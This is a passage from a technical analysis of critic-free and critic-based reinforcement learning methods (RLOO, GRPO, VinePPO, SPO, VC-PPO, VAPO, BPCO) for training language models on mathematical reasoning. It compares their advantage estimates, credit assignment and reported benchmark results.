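$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$$

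so including the answer's own reward shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 0.875 for eight answers. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

Dividing by $\sigma$ matters more, because $\sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt. Take a group in which a fraction $q$ of the answers is correct, so that $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. After the division, the correct answers together push with a weight of $\sigma$ per answer in the group, and the wrong answers push with the same total weight in the other direction. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over correct answers is $\nabla_\theta p / p$, and over wrong answers it is $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. Adding the two sides and averaging over all the groups that might occur gives an expected update, ignoring clipping, of

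$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

For each prompt, RLOO's expected update is $\nabla_\theta p$, the gradient of the success rate $p$. GRPO's expected update has the same direction but is multiplied by a weight that depends on the prompt's difficulty.

| Success rate of the prompt | RLOO | Dr. GRPO, 8 answers | GRPO, 8 answers | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
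| 50% | 1 | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 1 | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 1% or 99% | 1 | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale. With very large groups, a small gain on a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time counts five times as much as the same gain on a prompt it solves half the time. With groups of eight answers, the ratio is only 1.4, because most groups for the 1% prompt contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. In the limit of large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest near $p=0$ and $p=1$, instead of the average success rate $p$.

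Extra weight may be welcome on hard prompts, but it is harder to justify on prompts that the policy nearly always answers correctly. If seven of eight answers are correct, the single wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −0.77 in the example above. If the automatic check has marked a right answer as wrong, one of the strongest updates in the batch pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

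GRPO also gives each token less weight in longer answers. The full objective, given in *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. A token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore gets half the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens.

### The cost of one score per answer

All three methods give every token of an answer the same advantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example in which that is clearly wrong. The problem defines $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model restated the definition correctly, then started computing $f(4)$ instead of solving $f(x) = 4$ for $x$. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step and did not change at any other. If this were one of the five wrong answers in the table, RLOO would give −0.43 to every token,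 including the correct restatement before the mistake and the correct arithmetic after it.

These errors cancel over many answers, since correct restatements also occur in successful ones, but they add noise, especially in long answers.

Another problem is that when all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero. For $G$ answers that are each correct with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 1% of the time. RLOO is still unbiased, because groups with mixed results make up the difference on average. But groups with identical rewards waste computation, and on hard problems most groups are of this kind. Some of the failed answers may have made progress before going wrong, but a baseline that uses only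 final rewards doesn't reflect that progress.

Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training accuracy kept rising while the number of distinct answers fell and validation accuracy levelled off early. They attribute GRPO's weakness partly to imprecise credit assignment. Repeated training on a small dataset could produce the same curves, and these runs alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

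### Reasons for dropping the critic

The most obvious reason to drop the critic is that it leaves one fewer model to hold in memory, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out. However, using a critic much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT did, also saves memory.

How much extra computation a group baseline needs depends on how many answers per prompt the training would use anyway. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled eight for PPO as well as for RLOO and GRPO, so the group baseline needed no extra text in their runs. But a critic also works with a single answer per prompt. Qi and colleagues compared critics with Dr. GRPO using the same total number of answers. They gave Dr. GRPO 16 answers per prompt, so it trained on one-sixteenth as many different prompts in each round.

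Ahmadian and colleagues add that PPO is sensitive to its settings and takes specialized experience to tune. Critic-free methods are simpler but also need tuning. Kazemnejad and colleagues started RLOO and GRPO from PPO's settings and then retuned the KL penalty to keep training stable. They chose a coefficient of 0.003, thirty times the 0.0001 they used for PPO.

Another reason is that an accurate critic is hard to train. Guo and colleagues compare each prompt to a separate environment with its own range of possible answers. A critic trained on one set of prompts may not generalize to others, and with perhaps eight answers per prompt, it sees little data on any one of them. This fits the measurements of critics that misrank steps. It supports a group baseline less directly, because a group baseline doesn't rank steps. A group baseline estimates the difficulty of the prompt, the one quantity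 that critics already predict fairly well, and it doesn't need to generalize to do so.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue instead that reinforcement learning of language models requires little variance reduction. Training for robots and games usually starts from a random policy, where noisy updates can be destructive, but a fine-tuned language model is already a strong policy. Its vocabulary is large, but in any state it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Accepting bias to reduce noise, as GAE does with $\lambda$ below 1, would then do more harm than good.

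They tested this with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a dialogue dataset, setting $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward fell as $\lambda$ decreased. They also found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it improved results slightly. They then compared complete methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, with GPT-4 judging each model's responses against reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

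| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with the average of all past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a critic, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The experiment with $\lambda$ is evidence against bootstrapping, but it provides little evidence about critics, because the best setting still subtracted the critic's prediction. The comparison between the third and fourth rows is stronger evidence against the critic. An average of past rewards ignores the prompt, yet it worked at least as well as a trained network, so these critics seem to have contributed almost nothing, even as baselines.

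Results in the same table contradict the claim that noise hardly matters. RLOO's baseline is meant to reduce noise, and with only two answers per prompt it beat the average of past rewards by 3.5 to 9.7 points, though some of that lead may come from the additional answers themselves. The results support a narrower claim, that noise reduction is worthwhile when it introduces no bias.

The PPO result for Llama also looks suspicious. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, while RLOO's averaged about 60, so the PPO run may have settled on very short replies for reasons unrelated to the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF, where only the full response earns a reward. But even a 60-token response leaves little room for one step to matter more than another, so this conclusion may not hold for a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens.

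Precise credit assignment might also have a drawback. A model often solves a hard problem by trying something, noticing that it fails, and going back. If training penalizes every wrong step, the argument goes, the model may stop exploring and never learn to recover from mistakes.

Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of success on a problem, makes a wrong turn that reduces this to 30%, notices the error, which raises it to 90%, and then succeeds. With exact values, the wrong turn gets −0.5, the recovery +0.6 and the rest of the answer +0.1. A group average of 0.8 gives +0.2 to everything, so in this answer it does reward the wrong turn. But the policy recovers from that state only 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases the wrong turn gets −0.8, and the average over all cases is

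$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times (-0.8) = -0.5$$

This is the same penalty that exact values give. The two methods have the same expected update, so dropping the critic makes the penalty noisier but can't protect exploration on average. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ and PPO's clipping make the expected updates differ, but neither specifically protects wrong turns. Exact values also reward recovery more reliably. A policy that seldom errs on its training problems still gets little practice at recovering, but this is true of every method that maximizes success on those problems.

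### VinePPO step by step

Unlike RLOO and GRPO, VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, keeps a value for every state but replaces the network that predicts it. Its name comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO, PPO's predecessor, which estimated values by restarting the environment from intermediate states. This is easy to do with text.

One round of training works as follows.

1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 64 problems, and a script splits every answer into reasoning steps. For MATH it cuts at line breaks and punctuation, keeps formulas whole, and tries to divide steps longer than 100 characters at places such as equals signs. For GSM8K it cuts only at line breaks.
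2. At each boundary between steps, the policy reads the prompt and the answer so far and writes $K$ new continuations, by default nine.
3. The average reward of the continuations becomes the value estimate for that state.
4. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage. After the last step, the answer's actual reward takes the place of an estimate.
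5. PPO updates the policy on the 512 original answers and discards the continuations, which have no step-by-step credit of their own.

In symbols, with $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ for the continuations from state $s$ and $s'$ for the state after the step,

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

Monte Carlo estimation requires a lot of sampling. Guo and colleagues cite an average of about eight reasoning steps for MATH. An answer of that length needs estimates at eight states, including the bare prompt, and with nine continuations from each, that makes 72. A round of 512 answers needs up to 37,000. Fast generation software keeps this manageable, and continuations from later states are shorter, so the total takes less compute than generating 37,000 full answers.

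VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH, with both models that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained (RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B). They report that its rounds were even faster than PPO's on GSM8K, where answers are short. On MATH, each round took longer than PPO's, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds to match PPO's best accuracy, as the table shows.

| Model | PPO, seconds per round | VinePPO, seconds per round | Reduction in rounds | Reported reduction in time |
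|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the 7B model are consistent, since 2.8 divided by the slowdown of 1.87 is 1.5. But for the 1.1B model, a ninefold reduction in rounds, each 4.75 times slower, would save a factor of 1.9, not 3.0. The seconds per round are averages over training, so the rounds VinePPO needed to catch up with PPO may have been faster than average, but the factor of 3.0 still deserves some caution.

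VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests that it generalized better to new problems. This matters when hard problems with checkable answers are scarce. It made these gains while staying closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

The comparison favoured PPO in one respect, because VinePPO used settings that Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned for PPO. The two methods also differed in $\lambda$, although the paper describes value estimation as the only difference. The PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so each advantage was the final reward minus the critic's prediction. VinePPO's advantage is the difference between neighbouring values, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ over whole steps. Part of VinePPO's gain may therefore come from leaving out the randomness of what follows each step. Running VinePPO's estimates with $\lambda = 1$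 would measure that part. In practice, the changes in $\lambda$ and value estimation belong together, since a critic that barely ranks steps correctly is a poor basis for $\lambda = 0$.

### Why noisy estimates can train a policy

Nine continuations give only a rough estimate. Near a success probability of 0.5, one estimate has a standard error of 0.167, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of

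$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{9} + \frac{0.25}{9}} \approx 0.24$$

Most steps change the chance of success by much less than this. If a step raises it from 0.50 to 0.55, the estimated change has the right sign only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half right. VinePPO can therefore look hardly better than a critic when judged by single steps.

Monte Carlo errors, however, average out over training, because each estimate uses fresh continuations and its error is independent of the others. The error in $\hat V(s)$ doesn't depend on which step the policy takes from $s$, so it acts like an error in a baseline and has no effect on the average. The error in $\hat V(s')$ averages to zero for every state $s'$. The expected value of the advantage estimate is therefore the true advantage for any $K$, even $K = 1$. If similar steps occur 100 times during training, the standard error of their average advantage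 falls from 0.24 to 0.024, which makes a true effect of 0.05 detectable. If a critic consistently misjudges a kind of step, averaging over all 100 occurrences doesn't remove the error.

Even when a state's value is known exactly, subtracting it from the final reward gives an advantage with variance $p(1-p)$, because the reward is random. The difference between two Monte Carlo estimates with similar values has a variance of about $2p(1-p)/K$. This is the same at $K = 2$ and less than a quarter as large at $K = 9$.

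Monte Carlo estimates improve most on a group baseline once the outcome is settled. After a fatal error, every continuation fails, so the estimated values before and after each remaining step are both zero, and those steps get no update for any $K$. In the example with three correct answers, RLOO would still give each of those tokens an advantage of −0.43.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested $K = 1$, 3 and 9 continuations with RhoMath 1.1B. Accuracy improved with each increase, but small values also worked well, as one would expect from noisy but unbiased estimates. Larger $K$ made each round slower but reduced the total time to reach a given accuracy. They did not test values above 9, so the point at which additional continuations take more time than they save is unknown.

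Neighbouring steps share a value estimate, so if noise makes that estimate too low, the method records a fall followed by a rise. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, an answer that adds 2 to a fraction, two routine lines of algebra got advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. They describe both lines as neither meaningfully wrong nor insightful, but take the changes in success probability to be real. A single estimate that was too low by chance would explain the pattern equally well.

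### Segments instead of steps

VinePPO takes most of its samples at steps that don't change the value. Guo and colleagues' segment policy optimization (SPO) tries to place the estimates where the value is likely to change. It divides an answer into segments of consecutive tokens, which needn't correspond to complete thoughts. The advantage of a segment is the value at its end minus the value at its start, so VinePPO is the special case in which each segment is a reasoning step.

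For short answers they use a version called SPO-chain. It looks for *cutpoints*, tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9, and ends a segment after every five of them. A short derivation shows why confident tokens matter less. If the policy chooses a token with probability $\pi$, and the average value after the alternatives is $V_{\text{other}}$, then

$$V(s) = \pi\,V(s') + (1-\pi)\,V_{\text{other}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = (1-\pi)\left(V(s') - V_{\text{other}}\right)$$

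With rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of a token with probability $\pi$ is at most $1 - \pi$ in size, so a token with probability 0.99 changes the chance of success by at most 0.01. The effects of many such tokens can add up, but a decisive choice is more likely at a cutpoint. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a model multiplied the price of maple trees by 600 instead of 24, and the wrong digit 6 was a cutpoint.

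SPO-chain uses cutpoints both to choose segment boundaries and to decide which tokens to update. It applies each segment's advantage only to the cutpoints inside it, a technique Guo and colleagues call a probability mask. With nine continuations per boundary, it trained RhoMath 1.1B to 56.7% on GSM8K, the best result among the methods compared and 6 to 12 points above PPO and GRPO. It also took less time than VinePPO to generate samples. On MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, it performed about as well as VinePPO with far fewer estimates.

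Testing the mask separately gave a surprising result.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Adding the mask to ordinary GRPO, with no extra sampling, closed 7.9 of the 11 points between it and the full SPO-chain. When both methods use the mask, the segment estimates add only 3.1 points. Much of the apparent benefit of better value estimates can therefore also be obtained by excluding confident tokens from the update. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens that matter and may also reduce overfitting. It would be useful to know how much the same mask would reduce VinePPO's lead over GRPO.

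They also varied the segment length. Segments of two cutpoints worked slightly better than segments of five, and segments of a hundred worked much worse. The answers were short, so using a hundred cutpoints was close to giving the whole answer one score. Scoring parts of the answer separately therefore clearly helped, but shortening the segments from five cutpoints to two added little.

### Trees for longer answers

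Sampling separate continuations at every boundary becomes impractical for long answers, because there are more boundaries and each continuation is longer. For an answer of $L$ tokens with a boundary every $m$ tokens, the continuations contain about

$$\frac{K L^2}{2m}$$

tokens in total. With $K = 9$ and a boundary every 100 tokens, that is about 45,000 tokens for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 4.5 million for an answer of 10,000. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their experiments with longer answers because it would have been too slow.

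An alternative, SPO-tree, uses every sample both to estimate values and to train the policy. The policy writes six segments from the prompt, continues each with six more, and then writes six complete endings from each of the resulting 36 prefixes. This gives 216 answers per problem. The value of an ending is its reward, and the value of an earlier segment is the average value of the six segments that continue it. The advantage of a segment is its value minus the average value of the segments that start from the same prefix.

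At the last level, this is a group baseline with six answers that share a prefix. A tree applies the group average at several depths. The value estimates become less precise with depth, because the estimate for a first-level segment averages the rewards of 36 endings, the estimate for a second-level segment averages six, and the estimate for a last-level segment is only its own reward. Guo and colleagues consider this a sensible allocation because outcomes are most uncertain early in an answer.

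For 2,000-token answers and the 600-token segments used on MATH, the tree takes 198,000 tokens to generate, with 3,600 at the first level, 21,600 at the second and 172,800 at the third. Writing 216 separate answers would take 432,000. The tree yields advantages for 258 segments, which works out to about 770 generated tokens per advantage. Estimating advantages for the three segments of a single answer, with nine separate continuations per state, would take about 12,600 tokens per segment, although the estimate for the last segment would be more precise than the tree's.

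So many answers to one problem would make a training batch very uniform. Guo and colleagues therefore sample trees for 16 problems in each round and spread the answers over eight rounds, so each round trains on answers to 128 problems. As a result, some answers come from a slightly outdated policy, and PPO's clipping has to limit the effect.

One experiment compared SPO-tree with GRPO on MATH, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions. The token limit during training was 2,000 at first and 4,000 later. The table shows accuracy on a 500-problem test set under different limits on answer length.

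| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points under the tightest token limit to 0.8 points, or four problems, when the model has room to finish. SPO-tree mainly taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which Guo and colleagues attribute to more precise credit. But SPO-tree also used the probability mask in these runs, and GRPO did not. Since the mask raised GRPO's score on GSM8K by 7.9 points, this comparison can't show how much of the lead comes from the tree.

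Trees with four, six and eight branches per level performed similarly given the same amount of time, though smaller trees were ahead early in training and larger ones later. Dividing the advantages by the siblings' standard deviation, as GRPO does, made performance slightly worse.

For much longer answers, a tree needs longer segments, more endings, or fewer branches. Three levels divide an answer of 24,000 tokens into segments of about 8,000, each with a single score for hundreds of steps. Six levels would halve the segment length, but with six branches per level they would require 46,656 endings per problem. Two branches per level would require only 64, but each segment would have just one sibling for comparison. Guo and colleagues trained only on mathematics, with at most 4,000 tokens, so their results don't show which compromise would work best.

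## Which errors come from the way a critic is trained?

A critic's errors can come from its initial network, its training targets, the range of its output, or the choice and weighting of the answers in each batch. These faults are fairly easy to repair, and PPO with such repairs has matched or beaten GRPO on long mathematical answers. But most of the evidence is final scores and smooth training curves. Only one repair described here, training the critic at a few positions per answer, was checked against Monte Carlo values of unfinished answers. For the others, it is uncertain whether the repaired critic predicts better or merely harms training less. Most of the experiments again used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

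### A critic copied from a reward model

InstructGPT's critic began as a copy of its reward model, and this became common practice. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that starting the critic this way fails when answers contain a long chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes a final answer. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on hard problems, including some from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Soon after PPO began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no term for length, so the cause had to be in the advantages.

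A reward model is trained to score only finished answers, at their last token, and it tends to score unfinished answers lower the more is missing. A critic copied from it therefore predicts values that are too low at the start and rise along the answer even when nothing has improved. Each one-step residual then contains a small positive error, and GAE adds these errors up. When Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages by position, the earliest tokens had the largest positive bias.

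They conclude that the model comes to favour early tokens and so writes shorter answers. This explanation lacks a step, because a bonus shared by every possible next token doesn't change the average update. The missing step probably involves the token that ends the answer. Its advantage includes the actual reward, while the advantage of any other token far from the end consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions, which are too low.

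Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and the critic predicts 0.1 at some point and 0.001 more after each further token. Stopping there succeeds 30% of the time, and continuing succeeds 50%. Stopping gets an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Continuing gets only about 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, because the GAE weights at $\lambda = 0.95$ add up to 20. The update therefore favours stopping, although continuing is better. At $\lambda = 1$, continuing would get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the update would favour it.

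The repair is *value pretraining*, in which the critic learns to predict the observed rewards of answers written by a fixed policy. PPO starts only when the critic's training metrics have levelled off. Zheng and colleagues recommended this in 2023 for dialogue models, where it made training steadier. For long reasoning, it seems to determine whether training works at all, since the answers no longer collapsed once Yuan and colleagues had pretrained the critic.

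During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think that the critic first finds the right range and then learns which tokens are promising. The loss curve doesn't establish the second part, because learning which prompts are hard would lower the loss in the same way. A lower loss also didn't always mean a more useful critic. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. They attribute the decline to overfitting. Value pretraining removes a large position-dependent bias, but these experiments don't show that it helps the critic tell good steps from bad ones.

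### Targets built from the critic's own predictions

In standard PPO, $\lambda$ also determines the critic's targets. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has almost no weight in the target for a token 100 positions earlier, so the critic learns early values mostly from its own later predictions. Each round of training can carry information about the reward from later positions to earlier ones, but a target reaches only about 20 tokens ahead on average. If each round moved the information back by 20 tokens, an answer of 8,000 tokens would need 400 rounds, and the policy would change in the meantime.

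Yuan and colleagues therefore use two values of $\lambda$, 1.0 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They argue that regression tolerates noisy targets, while noise in the advantages slows the policy's learning. Their proof that the separation adds no bias to the policy's updates covers only the value subtracted as a baseline. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantages also include the critic's predictions for later states, and errors in those predictions still bias the updates.

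Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) combines value pretraining with separate lambdas. The table gives its accuracy on AIME at two limits on answer length.

| Method | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | – |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

Yuan and colleagues summarize the gain over PPO as a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. When both use the same limit, the gain is still 36.3 points.

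Without separate $\lambda$ values for the policy and critic, VC-PPO reached only 29.4%. This run has the same AIME and general science scores as one in which both values were 1, so the two are probably the same run. If so, the result shows that the policy benefits from a lower $\lambda$, but provides no evidence that bootstrapped targets harm the critic. The policy's $\lambda$ had the following effect when the critic's was fixed at 1.

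| Policy's λ | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

Ahmadian and colleagues, by contrast, found that lower values of $\lambda$ reduced the reward. If they used a single $\lambda$ for both the advantages and the critic's targets, as standard PPO does, lowering it also made the targets worse. The gain from 0.95 or 0.99 in the table may mean that a pretrained critic makes useful predictions within an answer, but a critic whose predictions hardly change would also reduce noise, by giving early tokens advantages close to zero.

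Qi and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they switched the critic from bootstrapped targets to observed rewards while keeping the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.99. The switch affected training, but the result doesn't show whether the critic's values became more accurate, since explained variance can't be compared across different targets.

### A lambda that depends on answer length

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long answers differently, because it reaches a fixed number of tokens ahead. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set the policy's $\lambda$ separately for each answer of length $l$. They choose it so that the GAE weights add up to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the length:

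$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha\, l \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, and Qi and colleagues later used 0.4. The table shows the resulting $\lambda$ and, in brackets, the approximate weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage.

| Answer length | Fixed λ | α = 0.05 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.95 (0.006) | 0.8 (0.0000000002) | 0.975 (0.08) |
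| 1,000 tokens | 0.95 (almost 0) | 0.98 (0.000000002) | 0.9975 (0.08) |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.95 (almost 0) | 0.998 (0.000000002) | 0.99975 (0.08) |

For long answers, the final reward's weight at the first token is close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of their length. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this weight is still practically zero, and the reward has substantial weight only in roughly the last tenth of the answer. The formula makes the reach of GAE proportional to the answer's length, but $\alpha$ determines whether the reward reaches the beginning.

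VAPO combines this formula with value pretraining, separate lambdas and four changes that don't concern the critic. With VAPO, Qwen2.5 32B reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 within 5,000 updates, compared with 50% with DAPO (an improved version of GRPO) and 5% with plain PPO. Three repeated runs peaked at 60% to 61%. The next table shows the results when Yue and colleagues removed one change at a time.

| Removed from VAPO | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
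|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Value pretraining | 11% |
| Separate lambdas | 33% |
| Length-dependent λ | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping bound | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token in the policy loss | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
| Several answers per prompt | 55% |

The seven drops in score add up to 123 points, more than twice the full method's lead over PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, so we can't use the table to divide the gain among them. The critic-related changes do matter most, since removing either value pretraining or the separate lambdas lowers the score more than removing any other change.

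VAPO's success with $\alpha = 0.05$ could mean that its critic made useful predictions over thousands of tokens, or that early tokens received advantages near zero and the policy learned mainly from the ends of answers. *VAPO* reports scores, answer lengths and entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices are), but none of these can show which explanation is correct.

### The same target for every token

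Using the observed reward as the target removes the critic's own predictions from it, but every prefix of an answer then has the same target. Li and colleagues show what this does to the loss. For an answer with reward $R$ and predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ whose mean is $\bar v$,

$$\text{average of }(R - v_t)^2 \;=\; (R - \bar v)^2 + \text{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T)$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalizes any differences among them. Li and colleagues consider this one cause of value flattening, the nearly constant predictions they found within answers. The second cause they give is that neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token and produce similar gradients, so training on all of them adds up many nearly identical updates.

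With unlimited data, the variance penalty can't flatten a critic's predictions, because the prediction that minimizes squared error in each state is still the true value. The penalty can flatten them only when the critic has to generalize from few answers, as it usually does with long prefixes.

SP³O, the proposed fix, trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, and otherwise leaves PPO unchanged. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

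| Model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

Li and colleagues also checked the smaller model's critics against values estimated from at least 128 continuations per state. The squared error of the SP³O critic was lower than that of the PPO critic by 36% at the first position, 11% at the second and 21% at the third. This is direct evidence of better values, but the comparison covers only the positions at which the SP³O critic had trained, and the two critics had different values to predict because each was tested on its own policy. The policy's $\lambda$ was 1 in these runs, so more accurate values could improve training only by reducing noise.

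It is less clear whether the two proposed causes explain the gain. Training the critic on three, four or eight positions worked well, while 16 or 64 did little better than training on every token, though results varied between runs. Three randomly chosen positions gave only 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, whereas fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through the answer gave 44.7%. Random positions are usually far apart in a long answer, so they should also have avoided most of the redundant updates. But over many answers they cover every part equally, as ordinary training does. The gain therefore seems to depend on which positions the critic trains on, not only on how many. Fixed positions may help because they leave out the beginning, where the outcome of a single answer is the noisiest estimate of the value.

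### Impossible values and rescaled advantages

A value is an average of possible rewards, so it can't lie outside their range. The usual value head isn't limited to that range and can predict a success probability of 1.5 or −0.3. Qi and colleagues examined this fault in their controlled test on 1,460 solvable problems. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds, with 1,024 answers per round. They used accuracy on AIME 2025 to check generalization.

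Plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$ collapsed even on these easy problems. Replacing PPO's clipping rule was enough to make training stable, so the critic did not cause the collapse. PPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. The replacement, DPPO, limits the absolute change in probability by the same amount for every token. Some collapses that look like critic failures may therefore come from the policy's update rule.

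Lowering both lambdas to 0.99 made DPPO unstable again, and Qi and colleagues used this setting to test repairs to the critic. They first passed the output $z$ of the value head through a function that keeps it within the reward range:

$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right)$$

The extreme predictions disappeared, and the training reward approached 1. An impossible value is always an error, so removing it improves the worst predictions. But the function changes slowly near its bounds. A prediction of 0.99 requires $z \approx 32$, where raising $z$ by 1 changes the prediction by only about 0.0003. A bounded critic's predictions may therefore be slow to approach 0 or 1 when an answer is almost certain to fail or succeed.

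Qi and colleagues next replaced the bootstrapped target with the observed reward. They then stopped normalizing the advantages, a step in which many PPO programs subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation before updating the policy. When a policy succeeds 99% of the time and the baseline is exact, the advantages have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Dividing by it makes every update ten times larger, just when the policy has little left to learn. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. Removing the normalization corrects how the critic's predictions are used but doesn't improve the predictions. It left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on AIME 2025.

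The last change was the length-dependent $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the model learned the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 later declined. Setting the policy's $\lambda$ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-dependent version gave the best compromise. Qi and colleagues call the complete recipe best practice critic optimization, or BPCO.

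### A critic that sees the reference answer

The critic is discarded after training, so it can use information that the policy must not have. Qi and colleagues gave the reference answer to the critic but not to the policy. This makes the value easier to predict, because the critic no longer has to solve the problem itself. It does not change the true value, because the prompt already determines the correct answer.

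In the test with 1,460 problems, training reward rose faster and explained variance was higher with the reference answer than without it. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked and declined earlier, apparently because faster learning on a small set of problems led to faster overfitting. With about 40,300 problems, the reference answer improved both training and accuracy on AIME 2025. Official solutions also helped modestly, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one.

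Explained variance can rise even if predictions improve only at the end of an answer, once the policy has written its final result and the critic only needs to compare it with the reference. That improvement comes too late to help with earlier steps. Measuring the critic's error against Monte Carlo values at several positions would show whether the reference also helps in the middle of an answer.

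On this larger set, BPCO outperformed both Dr. GRPO and an ordinary critic. The ordinary critic also used separate lambdas and a length-dependent $\lambda$, and differed from BPCO only in that its output was unbounded and its advantages were normalized. All three methods used DPPO and the same number of answers per round, but the two methods with critics used only one answer per prompt. BPCO also beat Dr. GRPO on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, and performed about the same as Dr. GRPO on the base version. Training a critic takes additional memory and computation, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, so the methods used different amounts of both even with the same number of answers.

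BPCO's explained variance was consistently higher than the ordinary critic's. Both used the observed reward as the target, so this is some evidence of better prediction. But each critic predicted the returns of a different policy, and the improvement could come from better estimates of each prompt's difficulty.

### Answers that hit the length limit

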